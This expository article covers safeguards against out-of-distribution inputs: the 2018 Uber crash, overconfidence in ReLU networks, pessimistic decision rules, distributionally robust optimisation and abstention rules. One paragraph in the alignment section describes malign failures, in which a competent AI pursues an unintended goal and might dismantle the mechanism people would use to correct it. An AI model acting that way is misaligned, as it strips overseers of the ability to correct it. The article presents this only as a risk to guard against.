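# Pessimistic decision rules and out-of-distribution detection as safeguards against novel inputs in AI systems

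## Novel inputs and the parts of a safeguard against them

Engineers build most modern AI systems by fitting a model, usually a neural network, to a large collection of examples. The probability distribution those examples came from is the system's training distribution, written $p_{\text{train}}$. In use, the system will eventually meet novel inputs, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are improbable under $p_{\text{train}}$ or come from a different distribution. Models often do badly on such inputs and can do so while reporting near-certainty. Researchers try to limit the damage in two ways. Some work on OOD detection, looking for a number that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones so that a system can decline to act on its own output. Others use decision theory to study pessimistic rules, which rank options by their worst expected result over a set of possibilities.

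A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a well-documented example of such a failure. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by an automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), comes largely from the car's logs. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds or so, the label switched between "other" (an unknown object) and vehicle several times, then changed to bicycle, to "other" and back to bicycle.

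Each change of label erased the record of where the woman had been, so the system kept treating her as a new object as she walked across the road. It predicted that an "other" object would stay where it was. Its designers had also not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

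Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The crash is therefore not a clear example of a rare input, and hand-written rules were partly at fault. But it shows that a system can lack a proper way to handle a situation that is common in the world. In this field, whether an input is novel depends on the system's training data, not on whether a person would find it strange.

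### Score, rule and fallback

A safeguard against novel inputs has three parts. The novelty score is a number computed for each input, meant to be higher the less the input resembles the training data. The decision rule turns that score into a choice. The simplest rule flags every input whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. The fallback is what the system does when it abstains, meaning it declines to use the model's output. It might ask a person or follow a policy known to be safe.

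Uber's car had a crude version of each part, and none of them worked. The label "other" and the flicker between labels suggested that the object was unfamiliar, though nobody had designed them as a novelty score. The rule for unknown objects optimistically assumed that they would not move, when it should have been cautious. The fallback was one person who had been watching the car drive itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse at it as the automation fails less often. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom re-created the crash on a closed course, a standard car of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting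 it.

After the crash, Uber changed more than the recognition software. It made the system keep an object's history when the object's label changed, removed the one-second delay, and put a second operator in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Why good test results say little about novel inputs

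Developers usually measure a model on a test set of examples held back from training but drawn from the same source, so the score estimates an average over $p_{\text{train}}$. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) uses the term distribution shift for cases where the test distribution differs from $p_{\text{train}}$. The average over $p_{\text{train}}$ then no longer describes the inputs the model receives. Even without such a shift, rare inputs barely affect the score. Suppose a kind of scene makes up one in a million inputs under $p_{\text{train}}$. A test set of 10,000 will contain no such scene about 99 times in 100, so a model that handles the scene disastrously will almost always get the same score as an otherwise identical model that handles it sensibly.

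Like earlier work, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to bound a model's error on a new distribution by its error on the old one plus a measure of how far the two differ. Such a bound is useful if the difference can be estimated, but a developer who does not know what inputs are coming has no way to estimate it.

One might hope that the model's own confidence would fall on strange inputs. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

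$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the classes. Ordinary training raises confidence on familiar inputs but doesn't directly constrain it elsewhere. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that confidence rises far from the data in networks built from ReLU, the function $\max(0, t)$. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The outermost regions extend to infinity. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, then $\alpha x$ eventually stays in a single region, where each class score changes at its own constant rate and the class with the highest rate pulls away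 from the others. If two classes score $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the leading class has probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which is 73% at $\alpha = 1$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 10$. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident outputs, only delays this rise.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, add that people often overstate what theory has established about ReLU networks far from their data, because the proofs do not automatically carry over to the smooth activation functions that practitioners now use. When they measured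 a network with one of these, GELU, its output still diverged on both sides of the data. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks do not have this flaw, because their scores fade with distance from the training points and the probabilities far away become nearly equal across classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class prevents the runaway confidence in ordinary networks too.

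Good image classifiers are normally highly confident. For one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top-class probability above 0.99999 on the usual evaluation images. Those images resemble the training data, so the figure is not evidence of misplaced confidence. But it means that a probability of 99.9% is below the median for that classifier and doesn't show that an input is familiar.

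### What can change after training

The mix of familiar inputs may change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes this as a move from $\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(x,y)$ to $\sum_i \beta_i\, p_i(x,y)$, with the same groups $p_i$ but new weights. Suppose a model errs on 2% of a group that makes up 90% of the data and on 20% of the rest, for an average error of 3.8%. If the two groups become equally common, the average rises to 11%. A detector that checks inputs one at a time would miss this change because no single input is new.

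Novelty scores are meant to detect new kinds of input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the relation $p(y \mid x)$ between an input $x$ and its right answer $y$ stays the same, since a cartoon cat is still a cat. The model still fails because, as *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) explains, inputs also carry features peculiar to one domain that happen to correlate with the answer there. A model that relies on those features makes mistakes when the correlation breaks.

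Under concept shift, the right answer can change while the inputs stay the same. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a language model trained before 2023 may still answer that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, when the correct answer has become Inter Miami. The right answer can also vary by place. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out that what counts as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is. A score computed from the input alone cannot detect such a change, since the input is the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

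A new kind of input typically leaves a model with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a fair coin, where no further training or context will let a model give heads a better probability than 50%. A classifier that puts 50% on each of two classes might be facing a coin it understands perfectly or an object unlike anything in its training data, and its output is the same in both cases. Asking a person makes sense when the person knows something the model does not, but nobody can predict the coin toss. Yang and colleagues caution that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty has limits. In their example of an ambiguous sentence, "She watched the man with binoculars", more training text will not reveal who had the binoculars, but asking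 the speaker would. Whether an uncertainty is reducible therefore depends partly on what the system can ask.

### Novel inputs and harmful inputs

Novelty and danger are separate properties. Call an input harmful if the system's ordinary response to it would do damage. All four combinations then occur, as these invented driving scenes illustrate:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A car ahead keeps its lane at a steady speed | A cyclist rides beside the car as it turns right, a common scene that the model handles badly |
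| **Novel** | A carnival float stands parked in a side street | An overturned trailer blocks the lane, and the model reads it as open road |

A novelty score, if it works, flags the bottom row. It misses the cyclist, and for the same reason it would miss a plainly worded request to a chatbot for help with a fraud, which may resemble much of the training text. Catching these cases requires a separate check for harm. The score also flags the carnival float. Such false alarms have drawbacks, and Uber made its car wait because it feared them.

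Distance from the training data can be a very poor guide to whether a model can answer correctly. Rocha and colleagues tested models on an artificial task, continuing a wave pattern beyond the training data. For a model that had recovered the exact rule behind the pattern, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries. Measures based on distance from the data rated those queries as the most uncertain, and ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, gave confident but wrong answers to them. This is one constructed example, and few practical problems have an exact rule to recover. Developers usually cannot tell in advance which distant inputs a model will handle well, so it is reasonable to treat novelty as a warning.

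### When a good average is not enough

Where errors do little harm, engineers can fix much of the problem over time by collecting the failures, retraining on the new distribution and repeating, while the model makes a tolerable number of mistakes. This works only if someone can still correct the system after each mistake. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster per decision barely changes average performance, but over a million independent decisions it gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

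In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, this reasoning supports a demand for worst-case guarantees: a powerful system should never fail too badly, even on a new distribution and even if it rarely fails. The demand concerns malign failures, in which the system keeps acting competently but towards a goal that nobody intended. It might, for example, dismantle the mechanism people would have used to correct it. Nobody expects to eliminate benign failures, in which the system meets a situation it cannot handle and simply performs poorly. The boundary between the two is not always clear, because a system that guesses people's preferences slightly wrong, and then searches hard for the plan that best satisfies the guess, can end up competently pursuing the wrong outcome.

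It is an open question whether anyone can deliver such guarantees. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause a catastrophe and train the model against them, but this covers only the failures they find. If each further failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, some failures that testers never found will occur in real use. A mathematical proof that no input leads to catastrophe would cover those too, but it would need an exact definition of catastrophe, which is very hard to write. Still, avoiding catastrophe may be far easier for a model than being right everywhere, so a model might manage it with room to spare. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores how to estimate the probability of a catastrophic event without having to find an input that triggers it.

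Abstaining makes the standard even less demanding, because the system only has to recognise an input as unfamiliar and have somewhere safe to send it, rather than respond to it correctly. This does not help against a disaster that starts from a familiar-looking input, and protection against other disasters depends heavily on how reliably the detector works.

### Measuring a detector

A detector's recall is the share of the inputs it should flag that it does flag. Its false positive rate is the share of the inputs it should pass that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose three familiar inputs have novelty scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two novel inputs have scores of 3 and 5. With a threshold of 3.5, the detector flags the inputs that score 4 and 5. It flags one of the two novel inputs, so its recall is 1/2, and one of the three familiar inputs, so its false positive rate is 1/3.

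AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so it does not depend on a threshold. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. The example has six pairs of one novel and one familiar input. The novel input at 5 scores higher than all three familiar ones, and the one at 3 scores higher than two of them. That is five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6.

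With the same AUROC of 5/6, the detector can behave quite differently depending on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would raise recall to 1 without adding a false positive, while raising it to 4.5 would remove the false positive and leave recall at 1/2. AUROC also gives every pair the same weight, so it does not reflect what the novel input at 3 would do if the system let it through.

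## Choosing a decision rule when the odds are unknown

A detector can flag an input as unfamiliar, but the system still needs a way to decide what to do next. The right choice depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely it is, and for an unfamiliar input there is little evidence of how likely failure is. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, and the rules can rank the same options differently.

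Suppose a delivery robot encounters something unfamiliar in a corridor. It can act normally (drive past), take a reduced action (drive past slowly), or hand over to a person. The table gives the value of each option in arbitrary units.

| Option | All is well | The robot has misread the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 10 | −200 |
| Reduced action | 4 | −20 |
| Hand over | −1 | −1 |

### Four rules applied to one choice

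Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. If option $a$ has value $u(a,s)$ in state $s$, and that state has probability $p(s)$, the option's expected value is $\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$. With a 3% chance of failure, acting normally has an expected value of $0.97 \times 10 - 0.03 \times 200 = 3.7$. The reduced action has an expected value of 3.28 and handing over has −1, so a robot that maximises expected value drives past. A slightly higher chance of failure would change that choice. The reduced action is best between about 3.2% and 20.8%, and handing over is best above that. Few engineers could tell a 3% chance of failure from a 4% chance on an input unlike anything they had tested.

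Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, needs no probabilities. It picks the option with the best worst outcome, the one that achieves $\max_a \min_s u(a,s)$. The worst outcomes here are −200, −20 and −1, so the robot hands over. It would do the same if the chance of failure were one in a million, even though acting normally would then have an expected value of 9.9998.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage suggested in 1954, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its value and the value of the best option in that state. If all is well, the best option is worth 10, so the regrets are 0 for acting normally, 6 for the reduced action and 11 for handing over. If the robot has misread the scene, the best option is worth −1, and the regrets are 199, 19 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 199, 19 and 11, so the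 robot again hands over.

The two rules agree here only because of the numbers chosen. If creeping past could lose 10 instead of 20, its largest regret would be 9, so minimax regret would favour it, while maximin would still favour handing over. If engineers then removed the option of acting normally, the best value when all is well would drop from 10 to 4 and the largest regret of handing over would drop from 11 to 5, so minimax regret would switch to handing over. Removing an option that the robot was not going to take would change what it does. This is awkward in a safeguard because engineers would have to recheck the robot's behaviour every time they changed its list of options.

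Often an engineer knows something about the odds, but not enough to give one number. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, studied a rule for this case. It takes a set $C$ of probability distributions, works out the expected value of each option under every distribution in the set, and ranks the options by the lowest result:

$$\max_a \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

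If the engineer is confident only that the chance of failure is between 1% and 10%, the worst case for driving past, whether normally or slowly, is a 10% chance of failure. At 10%, driving past normally is worth −11, creeping past (the reduced action) is worth 1.6, and handing over is worth −1, so the robot creeps past.

| Rule | Act normally | Reduced action | Hand over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
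| Expected value, 3% chance of failure | 3.7 | 3.28 | −1 | Act normally |
| Maximin over a set, 1% to 10% | −11 | 1.6 | −1 | Reduced action |
| Maximin | −200 | −20 | −1 | Hand over |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 199 | 19 | 11 | Hand over |

The set-based rule is equivalent to expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and to maximin when it contains every possible distribution. The same rule can determine whether a model should answer or abstain, and researchers also apply it to an agent's hypotheses about how its world works. Penalizing uncertain rewards is a related way to make an agent pessimistic.

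### What a set can express that one number cannot

In the robot example, an engineer could get the same answer by using expected value with a 10% chance of failure. That shortcut doesn't work when different options have different worst cases. Daniel Ellsberg described such a case in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Gilboa and Schmeidler report that people have been observed to be indifferent between the colours but to prefer betting on urn A.

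No single probability can account for this. Preferring black from urn A to black from urn B implies that black has a probability below one half in urn B. The same reasoning implies that red does too, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Using a set of probabilities removes the contradiction. Suppose urn B might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls. A bet on black is then worth $40 in its worst case, when 40 balls are black, and a bet on red is worth $40 in its worst case, when 60 are black. Either bet on urn A is worth $50.

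Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent ranks options in this way exactly when its preferences meet five conditions. Three are fairly standard: the preferences form a complete and consistent ranking, they are continuous, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The fourth is that mixing two options with the same sure prize, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. The fifth, aversion to uncertainty, is that an agent indifferent between two options finds a random mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on from urn B gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so the mixture is worth $50 even though each bet alone is worth $40.

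The theorem recovers the set from preferences an agent already has, but an engineer building a safeguard must decide which probabilities belong in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that a set can arise from missing information about how events are related. Suppose two safety checks each miss 10% of hazards. If they miss hazards independently, both fail on 1% of them. If they always miss the same hazards, both fail on 10%, and if they never miss the same one, both fail on none. An engineer who knows only the two miss rates can say that the chance of a double failure is between 0% and 10%, but any single figure would require an assumption about how the checks are related.

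An alternative is to treat every state as equally likely. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) points out that the choice can then depend on how the states are divided. With the two states in the robot example, the chance of failure becomes 50%, and the robot hands over. If an engineer splits "all is well" into four harmless possibilities (a coat, a parcel, a puddle or a reflection), the chance of failure becomes 20%. The reduced action is then worth −0.8, which is better than handing over, although nothing in the corridor has changed.

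The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz nevertheless thinks that an agent can always assign probabilities, and should do so because every rule for deciding without them is "terrible". The problem with equal odds doesn't refute him, since an agent may have better grounds for its probabilities than the number of states. But it does mean a precise probability isn't necessarily better founded than a range.

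### Two problems with caution over a set

An agent that judges each decision separately can turn down a sure gain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone offers an agent two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, each bet alone has a worst case of −10, so the set-based rule rejects both, even though taking both would guarantee a gain of 5. An agent that applies the rule to whole plans takes both bets, because it compares the sure 5 with the 0 it gets for refusing. A safeguard that checks actions one at a time doesn't make that comparison.

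Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. In Roger White's example, an agent knows nothing about whether a statement is true. Someone who knows writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. The agent can't tell which side is heads. Before looking at how the coin lands, the agent gives heads a probability of exactly one half. The agent then sees that the coin has landed with the statement face up. It has landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so the agent's probability for heads could now be anything from 0 to 1. The range would be just as wide if the negation had landed face up.

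A pessimistic agent would value a $100 bet on heads at $50 before looking and at nothing afterwards, whatever it saw, so it might pay not to look. For an agent with a single probability distribution, free information never lowers the expected value of its best choice, but the encyclopedia notes that dilation partly undermines this result. Philosophers still dispute whether dilation is irrational, but designers would not want a safeguard to give a system a reason to avoid information.

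### Training for the worst distribution

Training a model is also a choice under uncertainty, because developers pick its parameters without knowing exactly which inputs it will meet. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the set-based rule to this choice. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the field. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the loss, or error, on an example $z$, DRO solves

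$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

The ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the distributions that the developer wants to guard against. If it contains only the distribution of the training data, DRO is the same as ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. Kuhn and colleagues contrast DRO with robust optimisation, which protects against the worst single outcome in a set and ignores how likely the outcomes are. They warn that robust optimisation can be too conservative for practical use.

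If a model has losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 on three groups that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the training data, its average loss is $0.09 + 0.045 + 0.02 = 0.155$. If the ambiguity set contains every mixture in which no group's share exceeds ten times its original share, the worst mixture raises the 1% group to 10% and the 9% group to 90%, for an average loss of $0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65$. This equals the average loss on the worst tenth of the original data, which risk analysts call conditional value at risk.

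The table compares this model, A, with a more even model, B, whose losses on the same groups are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Limit on the growth of any group's share | Worst-case loss of A | Worst-case loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.155 | 0.312 |
| Twofold | 0.21 | 0.324 |
| Fivefold | 0.375 | 0.36 |
| Tenfold | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 0.6 |

DRO selects A when the ambiguity set is small. When the set allows shares to grow fivefold, DRO selects B, even though B's loss on the original mixture is twice as high. If the mixture never changes much, the developer has accepted the higher loss without benefiting from the protection.

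Group DRO is the version without a limit on the shares, so it trains the model against its worst group. In practice, the training procedure raises the weight of groups with high losses as it goes along. A developer can soften this with a penalty for moving far from chosen starting weights. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses the objective

$$\min_\theta \max_z \left[\sum_g z_g L_g(\theta) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z \,\|\, u)\right]$$

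where $L_g$ is the loss on group $g$, $z_g$ is the group's weight, $u$ gives every group equal weight, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $z$ has moved from $u$. For a fixed model, the worst weights are proportional to $e^{L_g/\lambda}$. With model A's losses and $\lambda = 1$, the groups get weights of 11%, 16% and 73%. With $\lambda = 10$, they get 31%, 32% and 37%. Even a very heavy penalty would therefore leave the rarest group with a third of the weight, although it makes up 1% of the data. The choice of starting weights can matter as much as the strength of the penalty.

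Researchers now apply these methods to language models, defining the groups in different ways. *RobustDebias* (2026) separates sentences with gendered language from sentences with religious terms, because training on the average loss can teach a model spurious correlations for majority classes. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, so that easy and frequent ones don't dominate the training. Developers can also use group DRO before the main training run. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoReMi, which applies group DRO to a small model to decide how much text from each domain to use when training the large one.

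According to the same work, outliers can dominate the worst case. Suppose the 1% group in the example consists of mislabelled text on which no model can get its loss below 2.0. Once a model reaches 2.0 on that group and its other losses are lower, improving on the remaining 99% of the data doesn't improve the group DRO objective. One remedy is to discard a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. But rare, important cases can also have high losses, and loss alone doesn't distinguish them from labelling mistakes.

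### Inputs that the training data does not contain

Reweighting can prepare a model for a change in the mix of familiar inputs. It does nothing for a kind of input that the training data lacks. If no training image shows an overturned trailer, the trailer's share is zero, and ten times zero is still zero. The same holds for an ambiguity set based on KL divergence. For a distribution $Q$ and the training data's distribution $\hat P$, the divergence is

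$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \hat P) = \sum_z Q(z) \log \frac{Q(z)}{\hat P(z)}$$

If $Q$ gives the trailer even a tiny probability while $\hat P$ gives it none, the KL divergence is infinite. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, every distribution within a finite KL radius of $\hat P$ therefore assigns probability only to data points already seen. A developer can't include the trailer by choosing a larger finite radius.

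Other measures do allow new inputs. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A set of all distributions within a total variation distance of 1% includes some that give the trailer a probability of 1%. If model A would have a loss of 100 on the trailer, its worst-case average loss rises from 0.155 to at least 1.15. But total variation ignores how similar inputs are, so the set can include an image of random dots as easily as a familiar trailer photographed from a slightly different angle. The worst case may therefore involve an input that will never occur.

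Wasserstein distance takes into account how similar inputs are. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it moves. Suppose the ambiguity set allows a distance of up to 0.05. Then 5% of the probability could move a distance of 1, or 1% could move a distance of 5. If the trailer lies 5 units from the nearest training scenes, the worst-case distribution can give it 1% of the probability, which adds about 1 to model A's average loss. If it lies 50 units away, it can receive only 0.1%, which adds about 0.1. So a Wasserstein set can include unseen inputs, but the farther they are from the training data, the less probability they can receive.

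This works only if the distance reflects what matters for the task. A change in lighting can alter almost every pixel of an image without changing what the car should do, while a small object in the road alters few pixels but may require the car to act differently. Developers also need to know the right answer for the new input to calculate the loss. For a slightly altered photograph of a dog, they can assume the answer is still "dog". Adversarial training, which is closely related to DRO, uses small alterations of this kind. But a road scene with an overturned trailer is more than a small alteration of an ordinary one, and copying the answer from the nearest training example could teach the model to drive into the trailer.

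### How large the set should be

A larger set protects against more possibilities but makes the system less useful. In the robot example, the choice depends only on the highest chance of failure in the set. If that is below about 3.2%, the robot acts normally. If it is between 3.2% and about 20.8%, the robot takes the reduced action of creeping past, and above that it hands over. Suppose the true chance is 1%. A robot whose set extends to 30% hands over, and does 8.9 units worse per decision than if it had acted normally. If the true chance is 10%, a robot whose set stops at 3% acts normally and does 12.6 units worse than if it had crept past.

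Data can help to set the limit. After a run of trials without a failure, an engineer can exclude any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Twelve such trials exclude rates above 22%, so the robot still hands over. After 30, the limit is 9.5% and the robot creeps past, and after 100, it is just under 3% and the robot acts normally. Kuhn and colleagues describe the same pattern in DRO. If the radius of the set shrinks to zero as data accumulates, and the data's distribution approaches the true one, the robust problem eventually becomes the ordinary one.

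Like any test result, such a limit holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the trials. There may be no relevant trials for a new kind of input, in which case the engineer has to set the limit by judgement.

An agent that includes every possible probability in its set, to be as safe as possible, can never learn. Suppose a new kind of object is either harmless or dangerous, and a dangerous one causes trouble in half of all encounters. If the agent starts with a 90% probability of danger, ten trouble-free encounters reduce it to 0.9%. If the agent starts with every probability from 0 to 100% in its set, the full range remains after any number of trouble-free encounters, because a starting probability of 100% stays at 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. It cites the statistician Peter Walley, who accepted that an agent can't learn from a starting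 point of total ignorance but pointed out that a set nearly as wide can still support reasonable conclusions.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls thought that people choosing the institutions of their society without knowing their own position in it would use maximin. Harsanyi replied with the example of someone in New York who has two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires the person to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the other job would be. Harsanyi added that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive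 over a bridge.

He objected that maximin makes behaviour depend entirely on bad outcomes that may be extremely improbable. He granted that the rule sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but thought this happened only where expected utility would recommend much the same thing. A robot that hands over control because of a one-in-a-million risk has the fault he described.

Restricting the set answers much of this objection. For example, the dull job might have a value of 10, the excellent one 100 and death −1,000,000. If the set contains only crash probabilities up to one in a million, the Chicago job has a worst-case value of about 99 and the person takes it. If the set extends to one in ten thousand, the worst-case value falls to about 0 and the person stays in New York. The decision now depends on how likely a crash is, as Harsanyi thought it should.

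Part of the objection still holds, because the rule doesn't account for how plausible each member of the set is. Suppose an engineer assigns a 90% probability to a failure rate of 1% and a 10% probability to a failure rate of 10%. The overall chance of failure is 1.9%, which makes acting normally worth 6.0 and the reduced action 3.5. A follower of Harsanyi would act normally. The set-based rule selects the reduced action because it uses only the 10% rate, and this loses about 2.5 units of expected value per decision.

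A defender of the rule can answer that the engineer's 90% is itself a guess. If the true failure rate is 1%, creeping past leaves the robot 4.1 units worse off than acting normally, and if it is 10%, creeping past leaves it 12.6 units better off. Acting normally is therefore the better choice only if the engineer is at least 75% sure that the lower rate is right. An engineer may be able to justify that much confidence for a well-studied kind of input, but it is hard to see what would justify it for a new kind, so the set-based rule seems more sensible there.

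## Deciding when to answer and when to abstain

The delivery robot had three options, but many systems can only use the model's answer or abstain and take the fallback. A classic rule for this choice, now called Chow's rule, grew out of work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading a character as a statistical decision, with a weight for each type of error, for each rejection and for each correct reading. Under the rule, a system abstains when the expected loss from its best answer is higher than the loss from abstaining.

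Suppose misreading a digit on a cheque costs a bank 20, and sending the cheque to a clerk costs 1. If the most likely reading is right with probability $p$, accepting it costs $20(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 1 whenever $p$ is below 95%. In general, if an error costs $e$ and abstaining costs $k$, the system should abstain when $p < 1 - k/e$.

Some errors do more harm than others, so a high probability of being right may not be enough to justify an answer. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of being ill, and the loss is 100 for missing the illness, 5 for treating a healthy patient, and 3 for referring the patient to a specialist. The expected loss is 5 for answering "healthy" and 4.75 for answering "ill", so the system should refer the patient even though the patient is 95% likely to be healthy.

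### When the confidence is wrong

If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower expected cost than Chow's, but in practice a model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose the cheque reader reports 97% confidence in its 7s but is right about only 90% of them. Accepting them costs 2 each on average, twice as much as asking the clerk. The bank can discover this by checking a sample of 7s and then raise the threshold for that digit alone.

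Nobody can check a sample of inputs that have not yet appeared. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from its training data in almost any direction. If the cheque reader were 99.995% confident that a coffee stain was a 7, the expected loss calculated from that confidence would be 0.001, and Chow's rule would accept the reading. A stricter threshold would reject many genuine digits before it rejected the stain.

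Better probabilities would not fully solve this. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that rejecting an input may be the best choice even when the true probability of its most likely label, under the training distribution, is close to 1. That probability describes how labels relate to inputs within the training distribution and carries no information about whether a given input came from that distribution.

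Another approach is to look for disagreement between explanations of the training data. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a parable about a US army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A hypothesis about tank type and one about brightness both fit the training photographs, but they give different labels to an American tank in sunshine, so a photograph of one would expose the ambiguity.

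A "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise, it asks a person for the label. Under certain conditions it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. But one of its hypotheses has to be correct, and Taylor and colleagues note that researchers know efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, which do not include neural networks.

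### A rule that ignores the model's confidence

The conservative classifier, a proposal from AI alignment research, relies only on its average performance on training inputs and assumes the worst about everything else. It uses neither the model's confidence nor a list of hypotheses.

Let $c(x)$ be the cost of using the classifier's answer on input $x$. Nobody knows this function, but testing has shown that its average over the training distribution is at most 1:

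$$\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,c(x) \le 1$$

Abstaining always costs $k$. The system has a forecast $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ of the inputs it will meet, and it must choose the probability $\pi(x)$ of answering each one. Its expected cost is

$$\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\big[\pi(x)\,c(x) + (1-\pi(x))\,k\big]$$

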